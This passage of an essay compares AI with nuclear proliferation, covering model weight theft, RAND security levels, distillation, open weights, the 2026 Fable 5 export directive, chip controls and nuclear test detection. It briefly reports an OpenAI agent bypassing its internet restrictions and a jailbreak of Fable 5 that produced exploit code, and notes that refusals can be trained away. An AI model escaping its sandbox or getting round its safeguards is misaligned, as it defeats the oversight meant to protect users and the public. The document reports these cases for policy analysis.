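| An idea, such as squeezing plutonium with explosives or a cheaper way to train | A detailed design, fissile material and factories | Working code, data and compute for training |
| A detailed design | Fissile material and factories | Data and compute for training |
| The working product | A way to deliver that one bomb | Chips to run as many copies as it wants |

Someone who steals model weights can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner may never learn of the theft. Stealing a warhead, by contrast, does not increase the number of warheads, and its owner will notice that it is missing.

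### What Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British scientists who had joined the Manhattan Project. He worked on the plutonium bomb, and in 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it, including its materials and dimensions. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy.

The Soviet Union spent most of the four years in between working to make plutonium. It had little uranium at first, so it took more than 100 tons of uranium compounds from Germany and opened mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe. Its first production reactor did not start up until June 1948.

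The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building its first atomic bomb. In 1951, a committee of the US Congress had estimated 18 months or more. Without spies, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. The saving could be smaller, because knowing the design sooner wouldn't have helped much if the uranium supply was what limited progress. Soviet managers also feared that the Americans had planted false information, so they had their own scientists check what the spies sent. Those scientists had a design of their own, which they tested in 1951. It was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful.

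### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A line that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second would transmit it in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. The model would also fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, found that a thief who has a model's weights needs only its architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of the model's calculations, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $1 million would buy more than 200 billion tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

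Besides the items on RAND's list, the thief needs software that runs a very large model efficiently and engineers who can keep it working. A single server with eight recent high-end chips has enough memory for a terabyte of weights, so a criminal gang could run the model on a small scale. Running tens of thousands of copies takes a large data centre, so export controls on chips also limit what a hostile state gains from a theft.

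Stolen weights also become outdated quickly, whereas a 1945 bomb would destroy a city as well today as it did then. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, a stolen frontier model is behind by a factor of eight after a year, unless the thief can improve it or steal the next one. An old model can still do harm, though, because many hospitals and small firms run software that last year's models can break into.

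### How well developers can guard the files

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the access-control system itself
- going round that system, for example by finding a less secure copy
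- attacks specific to AI, including imitation of a model through its answers
- eavesdropping on networks or equipment
- physical entry, up to a military takeover
- attacks through suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

Strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

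RAND also defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every sensitive access logged |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
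| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks except for production use, eight layers of defence |

In 2024 RAND judged that the fifth level was not yet possible. Its experts agreed fairly well about the first two levels, but much less about the highest. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

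They also argued over limits on outgoing data, and arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose a server produces 1,000 tokens a second for customers, or about 4 kilobytes a second at four bytes per token. If hardware capped the server at that rate, sending out a terabyte would take about eight years. A thief who controlled 1,000 such servers could take a different piece from each and finish in three days, but customers would get no answers in that time, so somebody would notice. A more patient thief who used 1 per cent of the flow would need nine or ten months, and by then the model would be out of date. Such limits therefore look worthwhile if the developer applies them to every machine that holds the weights.

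A commercial model has to run on servers that customers reach over the internet, which makes it much harder to isolate than a warhead in a bunker.

Developers have improved their security since 2024, though outsiders can't easily tell by how much. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders. They include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. These protections roughly match RAND's third level, and Anthropic did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft that appeared in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn RAND's fifth level into detailed requirements for data centres.

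The lack of a publicly known theft by a foreign state is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of such operations they knew of had never become public. AI agents may also add to the insider threat. An agent that can bypass its internet restrictions, as one of OpenAI's did in September 2026, might be able to send files out.

The level of security needed depends on whom a government wants to keep out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows from the non-proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and lists protecting weights as one of three ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. RAND's third security level is meant to stop even well-resourced terrorist organisations, so that aim seems achievable. Keeping weights from China or Russia would require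 the fourth or fifth level.

### Ideas and leaks

Algorithmic ideas are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques that make training more efficient or models more capable. From 2012 to 2023, such techniques halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A laboratory that steals two years' worth of them could therefore train an equally good model with about one-eighth of the compute it would otherwise need.

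A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but its ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. An employee can reveal an idea in a conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what the job requires. The Manhattan Project did the same, but this did not stop Fuchs, because his job required him to know the design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already take their lower-level measures. The higher-level measures would restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would slow the research that the secrecy is supposed to protect.

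Two well-known leaks of weights came from people with authorised access, and in both cases the developer could not get the files back. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

### Learning from a model's answers

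A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, because a country cannot learn to build a warhead by watching another country use one as a deterrent.

Training a model to imitate another model's outputs is cheap, though early results were worse than they looked. In March 2023 a group at Stanford spent less than $600 to train a small model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The small model followed instructions much as OpenAI's did. But *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models of this kind had copied the original's style better than its knowledge. They had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

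Distillation works better when the answers include the reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most generated with its own reasoning model, R1. One of these beat a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason by trial and error. DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, but American developers usually hide or summarise their models' reasoning, partly to make imitation harder.

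In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 16 billion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of the 10 trillion used to train the hypothetical model described earlier. An imitator therefore still needs its own data, chips and base model. Distillation is most useful in the last stage of training, when a few good examples of difficult work can be worth far more than ordinary text.

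Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so its account of how much they gained warrants some caution. A developer can limit imitation while it is happening by closing suspicious accounts, but it cannot recall weights once they have been stolen or leaked.

### Models that developers give away

A rival doesn't need to steal anything if another developer publishes a model that is nearly as good. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Two months later, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. With a doubling time of four months, these estimates mean that the best closed models were ahead by a factor of 1.7 to 4.

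Such estimates depend on the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, so an open model may look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use. The lag could grow if the developers that now publish their best weights stop.

Still, a lag of this size limits what secrecy can achieve. Perfect security at every American developer would delay the spread of a capability by only months if someone else reached it and published the result. Espionage saved the Soviet bomb program a year or two, and the Soviets had no freely available source of plutonium in that time. A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix the software that the new model can attack.

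### What nobody can take back

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then secretly took them apart in 1990 and 1991. It melted down the uranium cores, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted in 1993 what it had done. IAEA inspectors compared the uranium with the production records, examined the remaining equipment and watched workers fill in the shafts dug for underground tests. The engineers still knew how to build bombs, and South Africa kept the uranium, but no bombs remained. Making new ones would have taken time and might have attracted attention.

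An inspector could watch a developer delete its own copy of published weights, but strangers would still have the copies they had downloaded. RAND leaves published models out of its security advice because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can get another.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens its restrictions. Some restrictions are filters that run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the weights. Others are refusals trained into the model, which further training can remove at a small fraction of the original cost. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more durable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that a model trained without certain biological texts still lacked that knowledge after considerable further training on such material, though it could use the information if someone supplied it with the question.

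Some nuclear secrets have leaked in the same way. The smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan kept weapon designs as computer files. Switzerland announced in 2008 that it had destroyed a set found with members of the network there, but investigators could not be sure that no other copies existed. This uncertainty was tolerable because anyone with the files would still need fissile material to build a weapon.

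### The directive of June 2026

The US government's first attempt to restrict particular AI models as exports concerned access to the models rather than copies of the weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and received a letter from the Commerce Department three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence for such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

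The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable's restrictions. With it, Fable identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could reproduce the exploit. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models.

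The company was testing an accusation against its own product, but if its result is right, the directive withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

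The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence for items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither had previously been the basis for a worldwide ban covering every foreign person.

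It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A customer abroad sends questions and receives answers, but never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government might point to distillation, which lets a rival with access extract some of the model's ability. It replies that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt a program's machine-readable code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the original from it. The government's argument makes more sense as policy than as law, because imitation through outputs is a real problem. Even so, banning every foreign user is a crude way to stop a few laboratories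 that use thousands of false accounts.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos, and allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

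Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that controls on intangible goods such as software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical ones. Part of the reason is that customs officers can open a crate of chips, as CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* points out, but have no chance to inspect a file. Export rules have nonetheless long covered software and source code, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes.

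The history of encryption supports Sherman. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption software, but the program PGP spread abroad over the internet anyway. Its supporters also printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. The government lifted most of these controls in 2000.

The June directive, however, took effect within hours, as few controls on physical goods have. This was possible because the weights of such models stay on servers in the United States and only access to them crosses the border, as Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. One company can switch off a hosted model, even though the model is intangible. Sherman's comparison applies much better to weights that have leaked or that a developer has published. If Anthropic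 had released Fable's weights on 9 June, the same letter three days later could have closed the download page, but people around the world would already have had copies.

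## Fissile material and computing power as points of control

Once a model's weights have spread, nobody can collect all the copies. Governments that want to control AI have therefore focused on a physical input, the specialised chips that train and run models, much as earlier governments focused on uranium and plutonium. Officials can count chips and block their export. But the number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the amount of material needed for a bomb has changed far more slowly.

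### Why fissile material is worth controlling

A state cannot build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, however skilled or rich it is. Uranium ore is fairly common, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), the United States developed reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, for its wartime bomb. Civilian interest in reprocessing came later, from an unfounded fear that cheap uranium would run short.

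Radiation helps inspectors find and identify fissile material. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, and enrichment plants leave traces that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. In 2003, wipes from Iran's Natanz plant contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad, and later analysis largely supported this.

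But detection is far from certain, because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and lead shielding hides most of its radiation. ABC News shipped nearly seven kilograms of depleted uranium into New York in 2002 and Los Angeles in 2003, and customs officers missed it both times. Depleted uranium is harder to make into a bomb, but when shielded it looks similar to highly enriched uranium on a detector.

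The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The agency's table, in a copy held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

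Inspectors try to visit each plant often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. A significant quantity allows for losses in manufacturing, so it is neither a critical mass nor the least that a bomb could use. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal to cut the IAEA's significant quantities by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 kilograms of uranium-235.

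According to Moore, the IAEA resists halving the plutonium figure because it would have to inspect about twice as often and is already short of money. Big plants are hard to audit even at the present values. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Still, the agency has a unit it can count, and its values for uranium have stayed the same since 1980.

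### The case for chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of AI's inputs to govern and compare it with uranium. They credit it with four useful properties:

- It is detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can use a published algorithm.
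- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.
- It has a concentrated supply chain, with one or a few companies dominating several of the steps.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips is highly concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In 2020 Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia has had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so by this measure AI has a narrower chokepoint than nuclear weapons. Controls on AI chips would also leave most of the electronics industry unaffected, since fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022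 were AI chips for data centres.

Sastry and colleagues list several ways the comparison between AI chips and uranium fails. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with radiation monitors, and inspectors can't check them against a state's records by measuring radiation, as they do with nuclear material. Once a model's weights are released, other people can use it without training it, the step that needs the most chips. A capable model has more uses than enriched uranium. Nuclear controls developed over decades, often in response to crises, so they never formed one coherent system that AI regulators could copy.

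They add in a footnote that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. This matters for anyone who wants to define a significant quantity of chips. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a chip can go on working, so a developer with fewer chips can train for longer:

operations = chips × speed × share of time in use × time

Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, and a cautious guess is that developers achieve 30 per cent of that in training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 43,000 H100s for 90 days, or 11,000 for a year. An export controller would therefore have to decide how long a delay is enough before setting a limit on the number of chips.

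### A requirement that shrinks

Weapon designers learned to use less material too, but the Department of Energy's 4 kilograms of plutonium is only a third less than the Nagasaki bomb contained. In AI, developers find better algorithms and better training data every year, so they need less compute to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the compute needed after *t* years is:

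C(*t*) = C(0) / *g*ᵗ

At threefold efficiency a year, the requirement is 27 times smaller after three years. At sixfold it is 216 times smaller.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts it at only 2.1, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers about 3.5 from METR's time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch's index, gives central estimates of six for the most capable models and nine for those that made the best use of their compute. The highest estimate, about 60, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

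| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 9-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 43-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 216-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) | 729-fold |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 216,000-fold |

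Estimates vary this widely partly because nobody can rerun history with compute held fixed. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family, which shared a training method, to estimate how much extra compute improves capability. They then attributed the remaining progress to better methods. The estimated yearly gain from those methods was fourfold using one family of Meta's Llama models and twentyfold using another. MIRI instead tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of capability, and averaged the trends using subjective weights. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

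The estimates also measure slightly different things. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because some of the compute behind a distilled model was used to train the larger model it was distilled from. That makes sense for measuring scientific progress, but a government trying to hold back a rival should include distilled models, since the rival can distil too.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If that is right, a small group with few chips gains much less from new methods than the table suggests, and chip controls would hold it back for longer.

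### Delay rather than denial

Frontier developers are also using more compute, about five times as much each year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A follower may soon be able to train a model as good as today's best and still be well behind the frontier by then. Sastry and colleagues concede that efficiency gains erode control over any fixed capability, but they expect the strongest models to come from the few developers with the most chips as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. Controls would then delay others in getting a capability but not prevent it.

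The delay can be estimated. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as a follower, whose own compute grows by a factor of *c* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after:

years of delay = ln *R* / ln(*g* × *c*)

| Leader's advantage in compute | Follower's compute fixed, *g* = 3 | Fixed, *g* = 6 | Growing 5-fold a year, *g* = 3 | Growing 5-fold, *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
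| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 100 times | 50 months | 31 months | 20 months | 16 months |

Tightening a control to cut the follower's compute from a tenth of the leader's to a hundredth only doubles the delay. Stopping the follower's compute from growing achieves about as much, or more. The delays of eight to ten months in the top row are close to the actual lag of Chinese models, but this may be a coincidence, because the formula leaves out distillation, published weights and differences in skill.

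Such a delay gives defenders time to repair software, but it is less useful to anyone who wants a permanent halt. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, and the ban would fail if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Barnett, who works at MIRI, therefore thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require restricting research.

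### Smuggling and rented chips

Chips are small, valuable and easy to resell, so some of them evade the controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, an eighth of the number in the 90-day example above. Chips are hard to count once they leave official channels, so estimates of smuggling are imprecise. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000.

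The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in the published weights of leading Chinese models. These suggested that the developers had trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The fingerprints may identify the type of chip but not its location, so they cannot show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad. UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that leading Chinese laboratories had found access to such chips outside China.

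As American controls on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not buy the chips, but it appeared that they could lawfully rent access to them in foreign data centres. The American government had earlier advised that remote use was not an export, and that advice also applied to rented computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

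The Commerce Department released a rule to restrict remote access to advanced computing on 16 November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from other restricted countries, and chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Separately, most shipments to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries will need a licence. The rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, which was due on 19 November but was still pending when the article appeared.

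The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. On the assumptions used above, 750 chips perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a twelfth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that Sastry and colleagues give for GPT-4. If training efficiency triples every year, then after three years those chips could train a model as good as GPT-4 in less than six weeks. The limit is well below what frontier training needs, but the Commerce Department will have to keep lowering it to withhold any fixed level of capability.

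### The H200 and China's own chips

The history of Nvidia's H200 chip shows that the buyer's government can also restrict supply. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 rule required the chips to pass tests in the United States, where they incurred a 25 per cent tariff, and limited shipments to China to half the number shipped to American customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's push for chip independence while keeping newer designs out of its reach.

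Beijing then limited imports. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Beijing wanted to support domestic chipmakers and feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November 2026 awaiting permission to enter the mainland, although several internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On the assumptions above, 600,000 chips could carry out 14 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

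Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, but did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion of chips from the wider Hopper family there in the previous quarter. The H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's best chip, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes. A Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped.

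China can refuse American chips only if it has an alternative. Tom's Hardware described Huawei's Ascend 910C in December 2025 as slower than Nvidia's chips but increasingly serviceable. Jeffrey Kessler, the American export-control chief, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. Chinese factories still lack ASML's most advanced machines, so they take longer and spend more to produce good chips.

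Beijing's refusal of the H200 is weak evidence that China no longer needs American chips. Beijing may have accepted slower progress now in return for a domestic chip industry later. Chinese companies were still renting better chips abroad, and Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Lau had reason to complain, but the rule would hardly matter to Tencent if Chinese chips were as good as American ones.

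Nuclear technology has been smuggled too. A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so smuggling alone does not prove that a chokepoint is useless. Barnett worries more about how many chips are smuggled, because they leave few records and enough of them in one place could support a large secret training run.

### What outsiders can see

A data centre for frontier training can be as large as several football fields, cost billions of dollars and require permits and a major power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Barnett writes that relatively few large sites hold most of the world's AI computing power.

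Small projects are much harder to spot. The table assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Activity | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model with a terabyte of weights | 8 | 11 kilowatts |
| Renting up to the limit in the November rule | 750 | 1 megawatt |
| Training with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 43,000 | 60 megawatts |

A frontier training run is far easier to notice by its power use than a modern enrichment plant. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit of separative work. At that rate, the enrichment calculation given earlier implies that making a significant quantity of 90 per cent uranium in a year takes an average of about 30 kilowatts, roughly what 25 American homes use. The enrichment plants of the 1940s needed about 50 times as much electricity for the same output. Greater efficiency has therefore made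 nuclear projects easier to hide too. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, though Western intelligence agencies discovered it before it was finished.

A government could also put a data centre underground or inside a factory, but Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Splitting a training run among smaller sites would reduce the power used at each one, but the sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which internet providers might notice. A state may refuse to let foreigners inspect its military data centres even if it has nothing to hide.

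Satellites can show that a large data centre exists, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out requires the operator's records, inspections, or chips that report on their own use. Some governments have begun to ask for more information. Malaysia, for example, will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

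### Where the chokepoint ends

Computing power is a chokepoint for frontier AI development, which still depends on tens of thousands of chips from a few suppliers. It is also a chokepoint for large-scale use, because a country that wants a workforce of 20,000 copies needs a data centre to run them. This contradicts the common criticism that AI has no chokepoint, which one of the readers who replied to Daalder made.

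Controls on computing power are much less effective once a model has been trained. Barnett estimates that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Klyman and Piliero think that governments can limit who trains advanced models but can do very little once a developer has released one. Plutonium, unlike a model, can't be copied, so limits on producing it also limit how much of it others can acquire.

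Large-scale use is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because of better hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms alone account for a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. At that rate, a data centre that can run 1,000 copies of a model today could run about 33,000 equally capable ones on the same chips in three years.

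Chip controls are therefore better suited to slowing a rival state, which wants thousands of copies of the newest model, than to stopping a criminal gang, which may need only one copy of last year's best open model. Running that copy would take about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

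## What tests show to outsiders

A government that counts a rival's chips can estimate how large a model the rival could train, but not how good the model is. Strategists expected nuclear tests to show whether a rival's weapon worked, since other countries can usually detect the explosion. Tests were never an entirely reliable guide, because a few states built bombs without any acknowledged test. AI developers publish far more test results than any bomb programme did, but outsiders learn much less from them about who is ahead.

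### What an explosion proves

A nuclear test first of all reassures its owner. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, with Lavrenti Beria, who ran both the secret police and the bomb programme, watching. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Beria telephoned an observer who had watched American tests in 1946 and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" It did, so Beria rang Stalin, who already knew and had his own man at the site.

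Moscow did not announce its test and did not know that the United States could detect one, according to the History News Network. But American aircraft filtering dust from the air picked up radioactive traces. Scientists also extracted debris from rainwater, as Friedman and Lockhart recount in *Physics Today*.

Analysts can work out when such debris formed, which helps them tell a bomb from a leaking reactor. Fission produces barium-140, half of which decays every 12.8 days, and cerium-144, half of which decays every 285 days. The ratio of barium to cerium therefore halves about every 13.4 days:

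R(*t*) = R(0) × 2^(−*t*/13.4)

If the ratio of the two isotopes has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, the explosion happened about 27 days earlier. Other pairs of isotopes should give the same date. In debris from a reactor, the pairs give different dates because the reactor made the isotopes over many months.

Detecting the Soviet test took luck and a lot of work. The American system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all from natural events such as earthquakes, according to the National Security Archive. American agencies also had no spies who could tell them about the Soviet programme (Cabinet, 2009). President Truman announced the test on 23 September, less than four weeks after it happened. The test came one to four years sooner than analysts had expected, so the air samples corrected a serious underestimate of a rival's strength.

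Today a worldwide network listens for tests on behalf of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not yet entered into force. The network's stations record shock waves in the ground, sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive material. Seismologists estimate the yield *Y*, in kilotons, from the magnitude *m* of the tremor. One formula for explosions in hard rock is:

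*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a seismic magnitude of about 4.1, which implies a yield of roughly 0.3 kilotons. Its September 2017 test had a magnitude of about 6.1, which implies around 160 kilotons. The depth of the tunnel and the type of rock can change such estimates by a factor of two or more.

The 2006 explosion was the smallest of North Korea's six tests, so weak that some commentators doubted it was nuclear. More than 20 seismic stations still recorded it, one of them in South America, and governments had a first automatic analysis within two hours, according to the CTBTO. American air samples confirmed that the test was nuclear, according to *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test*, and a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, found traces of gas that supported this.

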